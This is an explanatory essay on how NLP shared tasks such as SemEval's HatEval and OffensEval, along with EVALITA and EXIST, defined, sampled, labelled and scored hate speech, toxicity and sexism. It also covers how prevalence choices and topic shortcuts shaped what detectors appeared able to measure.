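# How NLP shared tasks and competitions shaped which AI harms became measurable

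## What shared tasks are and how harmful language became a subject for them

A shared task is a research competition in which organisers release labelled data and then score many teams' systems on the same hidden test set. Shared tasks are common in natural language processing (NLP), the field of building computer systems that handle human language, and their subjects range from translation to the meanings of ambiguous words. Since 2018, dozens have dealt with harmful language such as insults, hate speech and sexism. The organisers of each had to decide what counted as the harm, which texts to use as examples and how to score a system's answers. Researchers who later reused the data also adopted those decisions.

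### From proposal to papers

SemEval, the International Workshop on Semantic Evaluation, is a yearly set of shared tasks on meaning in language. Prospective organisers submit a proposal of at most three pages. Under the call for the 2027 round, proposals were due on 13 April 2026 and training data had to be ready by 1 September. Teams run their systems on the test data in January 2027, and a workshop follows that summer. Reviewers judge proposals on novelty, likely number of participants, data, evaluation method, expected impact and compliance with privacy rules.

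Some of these criteria bear directly on harmful language. Reviewers ask whether annotators, who label texts using the organisers' guidelines, will reach "meaningfully high" agreement, which favours harms that different people recognise in the same way. The impact criterion covers the data's effect on future research. Proposers must explain why their task is needed, but no criterion covers how common or damaging a phenomenon is outside research.

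Task 9 of SemEval-2026 serves as an example here because its subject, online polarisation, is close to hate speech. *SemEval-2026 Task 9* (Naseem, Geislinger and colleagues, 2026) is the task's overview paper, the organisers' account of the data, rules and results. The organisers gathered texts in 22 languages from social media, local news and forums. For several languages, including Burmese, Polish and Chinese, they relabelled texts from existing collections of toxic or hateful language. They defined polarisation as a growing extremity of opinions, beliefs or behaviour that heightens conflict between groups. An annotator cannot see growth in a single post, so the organisers asked annotators the simpler question of whether the text was polarised. Annotators who answered yes also marked the type (political, religious and so on) and the rhetorical means, such as vilification or dehumanisation.

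The organisers recruited some annotators through the crowdwork sites Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and used trained annotators from the community for languages with few crowdworkers. Agreement between annotators varied widely. On the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, it was 0.83 for Khmer, 0.39 for English and 0.13 for Burmese. For German, on a related scale, it was 0.10. Naseem and colleagues argue that low agreement can reflect real differences in cultural and political interpretation rather than mistakes. They may well be right, but the scoring still compared every prediction with a single set of official labels.

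The organisers then split the 110,656 texts into 73,681 for training, 3,687 for development and 33,288 for testing. During development, the leaderboard, a public ranking of systems by one official score, was open, and each participant could submit up to 999 times. In the evaluation phase, the organisers closed the leaderboard and allowed five submissions, of which only the last counted. Without such a limit, a team could tune its system to the test texts by trial and error. The official score was macro-F1. F1 combines a classifier's precision and recall on one class, and macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all classes. The organisers also published the scores of a simple baseline system to give teams a score to beat.

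More than 1,000 people signed up, but Naseem and colleagues reported official results only for the 67 teams that had written papers describing their systems, with 69 papers in total. At SemEval, participants also review one another's papers. In the yes-or-no subtask, a team from Tokyo came first in 8 of the 22 languages with an adapted version of Gemma 3, a language model from Google. The best system in a language often scored above 0.8, but results were much lower for Khmer, Burmese, Italian and German. The Khmer result is odd because its annotators had agreed more than those of any other language. The organisers suspect that the models lacked knowledge of local contexts.

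### What makes a harm measurable

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) breaks a benchmark into four components: a prediction problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation parts, a metric and a public leaderboard. A harm becomes measurable in much the same way. Someone writes a working definition, annotators use it to label examples, a formula turns a system's answers into a score, and researchers can compare the results of different systems. Polarisation had definitions in the research literature long before 2026, but according to Naseem and colleagues, it lacked a standard dataset across languages.

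A score of this type supports a fairly narrow conclusion. Suppose a system *f* labels *n* test texts *x*ᵢ whose official labels are *y*ᵢ, and let ℓ be the penalty for a wrong answer. The measured error is the average penalty:

R̂(*f*) = (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ)

Freiesleben and Zezulka list conditions under which this number is a good estimate of the error on new texts. The system must not have learned from the test texts, the test texts must be independent draws from the same source as the new ones, and there must be enough of them. Even then, the estimate applies only to new texts from that source, labelled under the same guidelines. To conclude that a system can recognise hate speech in general, one must also assume that the labels capture that concept. A leaderboard cannot establish how well a measure captures the concept it is said to measure, which psychologists call construct validity.

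### From DARPA to SemEval

The shared task format is about thirty years older than its use on harmful language. DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, had funded early work on artificial intelligence that fell far short of its promises. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, credit Charles Wayne with restarting the funding in the mid-1980s by insisting on evaluation. In their view, no other kind of programme could have got funding in the US at the time. According to a conference abstract from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS, 2011), from 1987 DARPA organised most of its speech and language research around common tasks with numerical scores, at first to guard against fraud.

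This programme included the Message Understanding Conferences, in which systems extracted facts from military messages and news reports, and TREC, a series on searching large document collections. NIST, the US standards institute, traces TREC to a 1991 request from DARPA for a dataset of around a million documents. NIST paid for collection and labelling that no single research team could have afforded. Church and Hestness recall that evaluation sections were unusual in the field's papers in the early 1990s but standard ten years later.

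In 1998 researchers applied the format to word meaning, in an exercise called Senseval. A system had to decide, for example, whether "bank" in a given sentence meant a riverside or a business. Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig (2000) write in *English Senseval* that they took the form of the evaluation from the Message Understanding Conferences. Seventeen systems returned answers for English. The organisers chose their dictionary largely because its makers had already labelled a body of text with its senses, so the exercise could go ahead even if they got no money for annotation.

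Kilgarriff and Rosenzweig prepared the official answers, or "gold standard", with great care because they reasoned that a label could count as correct only if different people reliably arrived at it. They employed professional lexicographers, sent disagreements to arbitration, and had new people repeat the whole process on 1,057 examples. The two rounds matched 95% of the time, although this is a raw percentage and can't be compared with the kappa values for polarisation. Lexicographers had dictionary entries to consult. Organisers of later tasks on abusive language kept the gold standard but had nothing as firm to base it on.

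According to the SemEval (2025) proceedings, Senseval became SemEval in 2007, when it expanded to problems beyond word senses, and it has run every year since 2012. The 2025 edition had 11 tasks and 332 papers.

Several other series matter for harmful language. NLPCC, a China Computer Federation conference on language processing and Chinese computing, runs its own shared tasks. CCL-Eval is the evaluation programme of the China National Conference on Computational Linguistics. Italian researchers run EVALITA, which covers language and speech technology for Italian. IberLEF does similar work for Spanish and other Iberian languages, and FIRE, based in India, focuses on South Asian languages. CLEF is a European forum that groups its tasks into "labs". One of those labs, Touché, describes CLEF as emphasizing multilingual and multimodal information. Kaggle is a commercial platform, owned by Google,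 where companies post data and usually offer prize money.

### Four overlapping terms

Organisers have used several terms for the language they wanted systems to find, and the everyday meanings of these terms overlap. Jigsaw, a Google unit that works on online abuse, uses "toxicity" for rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments likely to make people leave a discussion, such as "Only a fool would write something this lazy". In the OffensEval competition, "offensive language" means any post with profanity, an insult or a threat, even if it has no target. "This damn bus is late again" therefore counts, although it does not clearly harm anyone.

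Hate speech attacks or disparages people for a characteristic such as ethnicity, religion or gender. "Immigrants are vermin" is hate speech by almost any definition, though it contains no swear word. A text that contains a slur is not necessarily hate speech, since members of a group may use the slur for themselves with pride. MultiPRIDE, a 2026 shared task, is about recognising such reclaimed slurs.

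Bias is the loosest of the four terms. In a text it usually means an unfair generalisation about a group, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", which someone can say politely. The organisers of GSI:detect, an Italian task on gender stereotypes, note that stereotypes often occur without hatred and can even have a positive meaning. A system can also be biased, as when a toxicity classifier gives "I am a gay man" a higher score than "I am a tall man".

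### The wave of 2018 and 2019

Jigsaw ran its first contest on Kaggle from December 2017 to March 2018, using comments from Wikipedia discussion pages. In August 2018 a workshop called TRAC ran a task on aggression in Facebook posts in English and Hindi, and in September GermEval, a German series, ran one on offensive tweets. AMI, a task on misogyny, ran twice that year, first in Spanish and English at IberEval (the forerunner of IberLEF) and then in Italian and English at EVALITA, which also ran HaSpeeDe, a task on Italian hate speech. In 2019 SemEval grouped four tasks under "opinion, emotion and abusive language detection", and two of them, HatEval (on hate speech against immigrants and women) and OffensEval, dealt with abuse. HASOC followed at FIRE in English, German and Hindi.

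Organisers had several reasons to take up harmful language at that time. Harassment campaigns had made online abuse a public issue, especially Gamergate, which targeted women in the video game world from 2014. In 2017 Germany passed the Network Enforcement Act, or NetzDG, which required large platforms to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and threatened fines of up to 50 million euros. Platforms had too many posts to meet such demands by hand, so they wanted automation. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that he expected AI tools to handle some of the nuances of hate speech within five to ten years. It is hard to say how much each pressure contributed. The German law can hardly explain tasks in Hindi or Italian, and shared tasks also spread by imitation, since a format that attracts participants in one language is easy to propose in another.

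### Competitions from 2018 to 2026

The table gives a selection. Where a series ran for many years, it shows only some editions.

| Year | Competition | Harm | Languages | Required output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Jigsaw Toxic Comment Classification (Kaggle) | Toxicity | English | A probability for each of six labels |
| 2018 | TRAC | Aggression | English, Hindi | One of three classes |
| 2018 | GermEval | Offensive language | German | Offensive or not; finer class |
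| 2018 | AMI (IberEval, EVALITA) | Misogyny | English, Spanish, Italian | Misogynous or not; type and target |
| 2018 | HaSpeeDe (EVALITA) | Hate speech | Italian | Hateful or not |
| 2019 | HatEval (SemEval) | Hate speech against immigrants and women | English, Spanish | Hateful or not; aggression and target |
| 2019 | OffensEval (SemEval) | Offensive language | English | Offensive or not; type of target |
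| 2019 | HASOC (FIRE) | Hate speech, offensive language | English, German, Hindi | Harmful or not; finer class |
| 2019 | Jigsaw Unintended Bias (Kaggle) | Toxicity, and bias in detecting it | English | A probability of toxicity |
| 2020 | OffensEval (SemEval) | Offensive language | Arabic, Danish, English, Greek, Turkish | Offensive or not; type of target in English |
| 2021 | Toxic Spans (SemEval) | Toxicity | English | The toxic stretch of text |
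| 2021 | EXIST (IberLEF) | Sexism | English, Spanish | Sexist or not; category |
| 2022 | MAMI (SemEval) | Misogyny in memes | English | Misogynous or not; type |
| 2022 | NLPCC Task 7 | Social bias in dialogue | Chinese | A bias class |
| 2023 | EDOS (SemEval) | Sexism | English | Sexist or not; category |
| 2023 | HaSpeeDe 3 (EVALITA) | Political and religious hate speech | Italian | Hateful or not |
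| 2024 | SHROOM (SemEval) | False or unsupported model output | English | Hallucination or not |
| 2024 | TextDetox (CLEF) | Toxicity | Nine languages | A non-toxic rewriting |
| 2025 | Task 4 (SemEval) | Sensitive content in language models | English | A model without that content |
| 2025 | Counterspeech task (COLING workshop) | Hate speech | Basque, English, Italian, Spanish | A written reply |
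| 2025 | CCL-Eval Task 10 | Hate speech | Chinese | Target, argument, group and verdict |
| 2025 | EXIST (CLEF) | Sexism | English, Spanish | Sexist or not; intention; category |
| 2026 | Task 9 (SemEval) | Polarisation | 22 languages | Polarised or not; type; rhetorical means |
| 2026 | GSI:detect (EVALITA) | Gender stereotypes | Italian | A stereotype score; scores by category |
| 2026 | MultiPRIDE (EVALITA) | Misreading of reclaimed slurs | Italian, Spanish, English | Reclaimed or not |
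| 2026 | EXIST (CLEF) | Sexism | English, Spanish | Sexist or not; intention; category |
| 2026 | ArGuard (ArabicNLP) | Hateful memes, harmful prompts | Arabic | Harmful or not |

In the first few years, nearly every organiser asked systems to assign a class label to a post. Some later tasks asked them to generate text. *The First Workshop on Multilingual Counterspeech Generation at COLING 2025* (2025) describes a task in which systems wrote replies to hate speech, with 2,384 examples in four languages and 11 participants. The CheckThat! Lab at CLEF 2026 asked for complete fact-checking articles. Language models have also become a subject of shared tasks, and one track of ArGuard covers detecting harmful prompts that people give them.

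The terms hate speech and toxicity no longer appear in the titles of SemEval's tasks, either the 11 announced for 2025 or the 13 announced for 2026. The closest topics for 2025 are hallucination, removing sensitive content from models and retrieving fact-checked claims. For 2026, they are polarisation and the language of conspiracy theories. SemEval's stated preference for new problems over reruns may partly explain the change.

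Other series still run shared tasks on harmful language. EXIST, which covers sexism from open misogyny to implicit behaviour, reached its sixth edition in 2026. EVALITA held no edition in 2025 but returned in February 2026. *EVALITA 2026* (Cutugno, Miaschi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the track on "computational ethics" drew more participants than any other. Eighteen teams entered MultiPRIDE, one of the tasks in that track. The most popular task outside the track, extracting technical terms from texts on municipal waste, drew half as many.

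## How organisers chose targets and gathered posts

People direct hate speech at many groups, and a shared task can seldom cover all of them. Organisers also have to search for examples, because most posts on a social network contain no hatred. HatEval, the SemEval-2019 task on hate speech against immigrants and women, is a good example of how organisers chose targets and found posts. Its organisers described their choices in some detail, 74 teams took part, and several related competitions shared its targets, search methods or tweets.

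### Why immigrants and women

The overview paper, *SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Basile, Bosco and colleagues, 2019), gives a different reason for each of its targets, immigrants and women. The organisers say that governments had become concerned about hatred of immigrants after the refugee crisis and the political changes of those years, and so had a use for tools to monitor it. For women, they note that misogyny is old and well known. They do not report how often Twitter users attacked these groups compared with, say, gay, Jewish or disabled people.

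The organisers' earlier work probably explains the choice better. Of the eight, Elisabetta Fersini, Debora Nozza and Paolo Rosso also ran the 2018 AMI task on misogyny at EVALITA, while Cristina Bosco and Manuela Sanguinetti ran HaSpeeDe, the Italian hate speech task, at the same event. A grant for the project "Immigrants, Hate and Prejudice in Social Media" partly supported four of HatEval's organisers and had also supported Bosco and Sanguinetti's work on HaSpeeDe. HatEval merged and simplified the label schemes from these two lines of work. Most of its training tweets about women came from the AMI tasks.

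The organisers of the earlier Italian tasks gave their own reasons. In *Overview of the EVALITA 2018 Hate Speech Detection Task*, Bosco, Dell'Orletta and colleagues mention the code of conduct on illegal hate speech that the European Commission presented with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube in May 2016, and complain that removal still depended mainly on user reports. Their Twitter data covered immigrants, Muslims and Roma, whom they considered likely targets in Italy. In *Overview of the Evalita 2018 Task on Automatic Misogyny Identification (AMI)*, Fersini, Nozza and Rosso (2018) cite an American survey in which 11% of women and 5% of men had experienced online harassment because of their gender.

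Public concern and research grants therefore came before the competition in this case. HatEval combined the two subjects under one scheme and presented them to SemEval's much larger international audience.

### Victims, haters and keywords

The organisers found tweets in three ways. They monitored the accounts of likely victims, downloaded the past tweets of users they had identified as haters, and filtered Twitter's stream of new posts by keyword. The AMI organisers had used the same three methods. The likely victims they monitored included well-known feminists and targets of the Gamergate harassment campaign, and the users they identified as haters openly declared a hatred of women in their profiles.

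HatEval's keywords deliberately mixed neutral words, insults and hashtags popular with one side of a political argument. In English the most frequent were "migrant", "refugee", "#buildthatwall", "bitch", "hoe" and "women". The Spanish ones included "sudaca", a slur for South Americans, and "callate" ("shut up"). Basile and colleagues wanted the collection to include hate speech, merely offensive posts and strong political opinions, since systems would have to tell these apart.

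Each method has a different weakness. The accounts of well-known feminists attract abuse of public figures, which may differ from the abuse other women receive. A hater's past tweets reflect that person's writing style, and a keyword filter misses hateful tweets that don't contain the keywords. Basile and colleagues don't report how many tweets came from each source, so it is hard to judge which problem affected the data most.

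The finished dataset had 19,600 tweets, 13,000 in English and 6,600 in Spanish. Of these, 9,091 were about immigrants and 10,509 about women. Apart from the older AMI material, most dated from July to September 2018. Crowdworkers and two experts labelled the tweets.

In the English test set, 81% of the hateful tweets about women attacked a particular person, compared with 3% of those about immigrants. Systems trained on this dataset therefore learned from examples of misogyny that were mainly insults to individual women, and examples of xenophobia that were mainly statements about a whole group. Some of that difference surely exists on Twitter too, but monitoring the accounts of likely victims would tend to exaggerate it.

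### From 10% hateful to 42%

Only about 10% of the tweets the annotators labelled contained hate speech. The organisers raised that share to bring the hateful and non-hateful classes closer in size, and 1,260 of the 3,000 tweets (42%) in the English test set were hateful. They did much the same for the training data and the Spanish data.

This is reasonable for a competition. At 10%, a test set of the same size would have had only 300 hateful tweets, making small differences between systems harder to distinguish from chance. Training would also have suffered, because a classifier needs plenty of examples of the class it has to find. The original 10% wasn't the rate on Twitter either, since the organisers had searched where they expected hatred.

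The English results were poor all the same. Among 69 submissions, the best macro-F1 was 0.651, from a team called Fermi, and the second best was 0.571. The organisers' main baseline was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, using only weighted word counts and default settings. It scored 0.451, and about half of the submissions (49%) beat it. A baseline that labelled every tweet non-hateful scored 0.367. Tossing a coin for each tweet would have scored about 0.50 on this test set, and at least three-quarters of the submissions did worse than that.

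Spanish went better, with a top score of 0.730 among 39 submissions. But the simple SVM reached 0.701 there, above the average submission.

The second subtask shows how directly the chosen proportion of hateful tweets could affect a result. Systems had to predict whether a tweet was hateful, whether it attacked an individual and whether it was aggressive, and they were ranked by the share of tweets for which they got all three right. Because 58% of the English test tweets were non-hateful, labelling every tweet non-hateful scored 0.580, higher than the best team's 0.570.

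The organisers examined the 569 tweets that all three top systems had misclassified in the main English subtask. Of these, 507 were non-hateful tweets that the systems had flagged as hateful. They were about 29% of all the non-hateful tweets in the test set, so each system wrongly flagged at least that share. In one, a woman describes how her mother showed off new shoes and called herself a "Bitch", and adds that she loves her. The other 62 were hateful tweets that all three systems missed, including one that said there were no innocent people in detention centres.

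Swear words in friendly use are only part of the explanation, since such tweets could occur in the training data too. *Fermi at SemEval-2019 Task 5* (Indurthi, Syed and colleagues, 2019) describes the winning system, which used a ready-made sentence encoder from Google to turn each tweet into a list of numbers and then applied an SVM. This combination had a macro-F1 of only 0.415 on the development set, while another that the team tried reached 0.712. The team reports exactly the same low score for a different encoder, so the 0.415 may be a copying error. They suspect that the development and test sets had different distributions.

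The data gives some support to that suspicion. Most of the training tweets about women came from the earlier AMI collection. The organisers kept the share of hateful tweets nearly constant between the training and test sets, but attacks on individuals made up 65% of the hateful English tweets about women in the training set and 81% in the test set.

### What prevalence does to precision

Prevalence is the share of texts in a collection that belong to the harmful class. It matters because it largely determines how far anyone can trust a flag. The usual measure of that trust is precision, the share of flagged tweets that really are hateful. Let *p* be the prevalence, *h* the hit rate (the share of hateful tweets that a system flags) and *f* the false-alarm rate (the share of non-hateful tweets that it flags by mistake). Then:

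precision = *hp* / (*hp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

Suppose a system flags 80% of hateful tweets and 20% of other tweets, and it receives 10,000 tweets. At HatEval's prevalence of 42%, 4,200 of the tweets are hateful. The system flags 3,360 of them and 1,160 others, so its precision, the share of flagged tweets that are hateful, is 74%. At 10% prevalence, the same system flags 800 hateful tweets and 1,800 others, and its precision drops to 31%. At 1%, it flags 80 hateful tweets and 1,980 others, and its precision is 4%.

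The example keeps the false-alarm rate at 20%, which is probably too pessimistic. The non-hateful tweets in HatEval tend to be hard to classify because many mention refugees or contain an insult. Random tweets are more likely to be about everyday subjects, and few systems would mistake those for hatred. Still, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 0.3% to keep precision at 74% when only 1% of tweets are hateful. HatEval's results can't show whether any system would reach that rate, because the test set had no random sample of ordinary tweets.

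### The same targets in other competitions

Organisers ran three shared tasks on automatic misogyny identification (AMI). Fersini, Rosso and Anzovino (2018) report in *Overview of the task on automatic misogyny identification at IberEval 2018* that 11 teams from five countries took part in the first. For the EVALITA edition later that year, the organisers used combinations of keywords to select 10,000 tweets in each language and released 5,000 of them, close to half of which were misogynous.

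Some kinds of misogyny hardly appeared in that data. Only 26 of the 2,340 misogynous tweets in Italian were labelled "derailing", the organisers' category for posts that justify the abuse of women or deny men's responsibility for it. Keyword searches are a poor way to find derailing because it has no obvious vocabulary of its own. The organisers said that future data should do more to capture the rarer categories. They also concluded that the teams had dealt satisfactorily with the basic question of whether a tweet was misogynous. That seems generous for English, where the best system was right on 70% of the test tweets and answering "not misogynous" every time would have been right on 54%.

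The third AMI task used only Italian tweets and added a subtask on the fairness of the systems (Fersini, Nozza and Rosso, *AMI @ EVALITA2020*). MAMI later extended misogyny detection from tweets to memes, and EXIST widened the target to sexism.

HaSpeeDe kept its targets for two editions. In 2018 the organisers used two existing collections, one of tweets and one of Facebook comments. Researchers had gathered the tweets by searching for neutral words connected with immigrants, Muslims and Roma, and 32% of the tweets in the task were hateful. Another group had taken the Facebook comments from pages where they suspected they would find hatred, including pages about the politicians Matteo Salvini and Matteo Renzi, and just over half of those comments were hateful. When systems were trained and tested on the same platform, the best scores were 0.80 on tweets and 0.83 on Facebook comments. When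 they were trained on one platform and tested on the other, the best scores were 0.65 and 0.70. Bosco and colleagues attributed the drop partly to the different shares of hate speech and partly to the wider range of hatred in the Facebook data.

The second edition had 14 teams. The organisers reused the tweets from 2018 and added newer ones from Contro l'Odio ("Against Hatred"), an Italian project that monitors hate speech (Sanguinetti, Comandini and colleagues, 2020, *HaSpeeDe 2 @ EVALITA2020*). A second test set consisted of newspaper headlines about immigrants. The best score was 0.81 on tweets and 0.77 on headlines. Headlines look much less like tweets than Facebook comments do, yet the systems did better on them than the 2018 systems did when the platform changed. Sanguinetti and colleagues suggest that having the same target mattered more than a similar style. Some of the improvement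 may also be due to language models that did not exist in 2018, which many teams used in 2020.

In 2023 the organisers turned to politics and religion. *HaSpeeDe3 at EVALITA 2023* (Lai, Celli and colleagues, 2023) describes hatred of politicians and policymakers as important but under-researched. The organisers started from hashtags about decrees and the budget law and used no offensive words as search terms. They also raised the share of hateful tweets from 11.8% to 40.6%, but the only step they mention is removing 1,000 tweets from the collection, which is too few to produce such a rise. Systems trained on the political tweets scored up to 0.91 on other political tweets but at most 0.65 on tweets about Christianity, Islam and Judaism. The two test sets differed both in topic and in the share of hateful tweets, which was half for the political set and only 16% for the religious one.

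| Data | Main way of finding texts | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|
| AMI 2018 (EVALITA), English | Keywords, victims' accounts, haters' histories | 45% |
| AMI 2018 (EVALITA), Italian | Keywords, victims' accounts, haters' histories | 47% |
| HaSpeeDe 2018, tweets | Neutral keywords | 32% |
| HaSpeeDe 2018, Facebook | Pages suspected of containing hatred | 51% |
| HatEval 2019, English test set | Keywords, victims' accounts, haters' histories | 42% |
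| HaSpeeDe 2020, tweets | Neutral keywords | 42% |
| HaSpeeDe 2023, politics | Political hashtags | 41% |
| HaSpeeDe 2023, religion | Names of religions and related words | 16% |

### Topic words as clues

The HaSpeeDe organisers avoided offensive search terms in 2023 because of research on how the method of finding posts affects what systems learn. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) compared six datasets, including those from Jigsaw's first contest and TRAC but not HatEval's. For three of them, researchers had started with random posts and then raised the share of abuse in some way. For the rest, they had chosen topics or search words likely to lead to abuse.

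Searching by topic seems to be a fairly good way of finding implicit abuse, such as a remark that the writer has never had an intelligent conversation with a woman. Wiegand and colleagues counted how many abusive posts contained a word from a list of abusive words. In Jigsaw's data 77% did, compared with only 33% in TRAC's, which came from Facebook pages on contentious topics. The remainder was mostly implicit abuse. However, the six datasets they compared came from different websites, where people may insult each other in different ways, so the search method may not explain all of the difference.

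Implicit abuse ought to be harder to detect, and scores were lower on two of the three topic-based datasets. The exception was a popular Twitter dataset on racism and sexism that Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published in 2016. Only 44% of its abusive tweets contained an abusive word, yet a simple classifier reached an F1 of 80.5 out of 100 on it.

Wiegand and colleagues found that the classifier relied on clues that had little to do with abuse. Many of the sexist tweets were about women as football commentators, so "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. In a random sample of 500 tweets that mentioned football or sport, the classifier flagged 70% as abusive, although at most 5% were. Removing 25 topic words like "football" from the original dataset lowered the score to 74.7, and removing the 17 words that Waseem and Hovy had searched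 for lowered it to 76.3.

Another problem was that two accounts had written more than 70% of the sexist tweets, and a single account had written 99% of the racist ones. A system could do well by learning to recognise those three people. HatEval's second method, downloading the histories of known haters, could create the same problem, but nobody in these studies checked how many authors HatEval's hateful tweets came from.

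Training on one dataset and testing on another exposes such shortcuts. A classifier trained on Jigsaw's data scored 85.8 on a Twitter dataset that was close to a random sample. One trained on Waseem and Hovy's tweets scored 60.9 on the same test, even though its training data also came from Twitter. Wiegand and colleagues recommend such tests and a limit on posts per author. They also suggest adding random posts that contain the suspicious topic words. In a later position paper, *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand and co-authors argue that existing datasets still make implicit abuse hard to learn and propose studying it one subtype at a time.

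### Pooling as an alternative to keywords

A dataset gathered by searching for slurs leaves out hatred that people express in other words. In *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection*, Rahman, Murthy and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this with pooling, a method the TREC search competitions have used for decades. TREC's organisers can't label millions of documents for every query, so they label only those that at least one of many different search systems ranks highly.

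Rahman and colleagues began with a large random sample of tweets. They trained five types of classifier on each of five earlier datasets, including HatEval's, and used all the resulting models to score every tweet. Tweets that scored above a threshold on any model went into a pool. The researchers then drew tweets from the pool at random, because taking only the highest-scoring ones had produced too little variety, and paid crowdworkers to label them.

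In the final set of about 5,000 tweets, 14.1% were hateful, well below HatEval's 42% but several times the rate in a random sample. For every 100 hateful tweets that contained a known hate word, there were 14.6 others that contained none. The best earlier dataset in the comparison, which combined random sampling with keywords, had 10.4. Datasets built only from lists of hate words contain no such tweets by definition.

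The extra tweets were difficult for existing methods. A classifier based on the language model BERT had an F1 of 48 for the hateful class on tweets with hate words and 27 on tweets without them, though the second score is very uncertain because it comes from only 15 hateful tweets. Pooling also inherits some of the limits of older datasets. If none of the models recognises a type of hatred, no tweet of that type reaches the annotators unless a model happens to flag one for another reason.

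The researchers also simulated active learning, in which a single classifier repeatedly picks the next tweet for a person to label and learns from the answer. This method found about 80% of the hateful tweets with half the labelling effort, and it can start from a handful of examples instead of old datasets. But they tested it only on tweets that pooling had already selected.

### A random sample of one day

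The most direct way to learn how detection performs on ordinary posts is to label a random sample, but this requires a very large number of labels to find very few hateful posts. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this for Twitter in *HateDay*. They started with all the tweets from 24 hours in September 2022, about 375 million, and drew 20,000 original tweets for each of eight languages and each of four countries where English dominates Twitter. Three annotators labelled each of the 240,000 tweets as hateful, offensive or neutral.

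On average, 0.7% of posts were hateful. The share was 1.0% in German, 0.4% in English and 0.3% in Indonesian. Among countries, it ranged from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India. These figures are close to the last case in the calculation above and far from those in the table of competitions. They are shares of posts rather than views, and Tonneau and colleagues suspect that recommendation algorithms spread hate speech more widely than its share of posts would suggest. They cite a UNESCO survey in which two-thirds of social media users said they often came across it.

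They then tested two general language models and publicly available detectors, including Jigsaw's Perspective API. They measured average precision, which summarises a system's precision over all possible flagging thresholds. The mean was 87.2% on HateCheck, a set of short sentences that researchers wrote to test particular skills. It was 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

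Part of the steep drop is due to how rare hateful tweets are in the data. A system that ranked tweets at random would have an average precision roughly equal to the prevalence, or about 0.7% here, so 9.4% is far better than chance. Hatred is usually much more common in academic datasets, and the same system would score higher on them even if it found each tweet equally hard. Tonneau and colleagues ran their tests in 2024, and the two language models were small, with 8 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence of how the strongest models of 2026 would do. The number of hateful tweets was also low, from 31 for Kenya to 430 for India.

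Prevalence is not the only problem, because detectors also mistook offensive tweets for hateful ones. Among the 50 tweets that the best detector for each language or country ranked as most hateful, almost a third were offensive but attacked no group. Such tweets are common, with 2.5 for every hateful tweet in French and 19 in Portuguese. A competition dataset with many hateful tweets and few ordinary insults would hide this problem.

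Errors on this scale create a lot of work for a platform's human moderators. Tonneau and colleagues calculated that reviewing the highest-scoring 10% of tweets would catch between 70% and 90% of hateful tweets in most of the languages and countries. In English, that 10% would be 5.1 million tweets a day. Reviewing only the top 1% would catch 20% to 40% in most places.

The choice of targets also seems to matter. The researchers compared the groups that hate speech datasets cover in each language or country with the groups that people attacked in the random tweets. Detection was better where the two matched more closely (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples). The amount of labelled data was not significantly related to performance. Twelve samples are too few to establish a cause, but the result fits what the HaSpeeDe organisers suspected about their headlines.

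The largest mismatch was in hatred of political groups. It was much more common in the tweets than in the datasets in eight of the 12 samples, and in German it made up 66% of all hate speech. This result depends on how hate speech is defined, because many definitions don't cover political opinion. Tonneau and colleagues counted "Greens are vermin" as hateful. HatEval's rules would have classed the same tweet as non-hateful, since it attacks neither immigrants nor women.

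## How label schemes divided harmful language into classes

HatEval and OffensEval ran at SemEval in the same year and both used tweets, but their label schemes (the sets of classes that annotators may assign to a text) differed. "Greens are vermin" would have counted as non-hateful under HatEval's rules, but as offensive, targeted and aimed at a group in OffensEval. If a scheme has no separate class for a harm, the organisers cannot report how well systems detect it.

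### The three levels of OffensEval

The OffensEval organisers built the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) for the task and described it in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media* (Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues, 2019). Earlier researchers had mostly studied one kind of abuse at a time, such as hate speech or cyberbullying. The organisers wanted one scheme to cover all these kinds, so they had annotators answer up to three questions about each tweet.

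The first question was whether the tweet was offensive. Profanity counted even when it was aimed at nobody, as in "Worst damn day of my life". Insults and threats counted even without swear words, whether "veiled or direct". A tweet such as "What a generous offer" was labeled not offensive.

Annotators then decided whether each offensive tweet had a target. The tweet about the bad day has none, so it is "untargeted", while "You are an idiot" is "targeted". Finally, annotators classified the target of each targeted tweet. "That senator is a clown" is aimed at an individual and "Liberals are hopeless" at a group. "This football league is a joke" goes under "other", which covers organisations, events and issues.

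| Label | Tweets | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Not offensive | 9,460 | 67% |
| Offensive, untargeted | 551 | 4% |
| Offensive, aimed at an individual | 2,507 | 18% |
| Offensive, aimed at a group | 1,152 | 8% |
| Offensive, aimed at something else | 430 | 3% |
| All | 14,100 | 100% |

The 4,640 offensive tweets make up a third of the collection because the organisers wanted a share of around 30%. They took half of the tweets from searches for political terms such as "MAGA", "antifa" and "gun control", which had returned a lot of offensive material. Twitter's filter for unsafe content was the best source, since 59% of the tweets it flagged were offensive.

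### Hate speech without a label

None of these classes is called hate speech. Zampieri and colleagues wrote that many insults and threats against groups match what people commonly understand as hate speech, and that those against individuals are often called cyberbullying. Most hate speech in the data therefore probably carries the "group" label, but some does not, and the label also covers posts that are not hate speech.

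"Group" covers more than hate speech because the organisers' definition included political affiliation. In one of their examples of the class, a Twitter user asks what is wrong with "these idiots" without mentioning ethnicity, religion or gender. The class also leaves out some hate speech, since a racist insult to one person belongs under "individual", along with remarks about a senator's intelligence. This matters most for misogyny, because the hateful tweets about women in HatEval's English test set were mainly insults to one person, and OffensEval's scheme would have separated nearly all of those from attacks on women in general.

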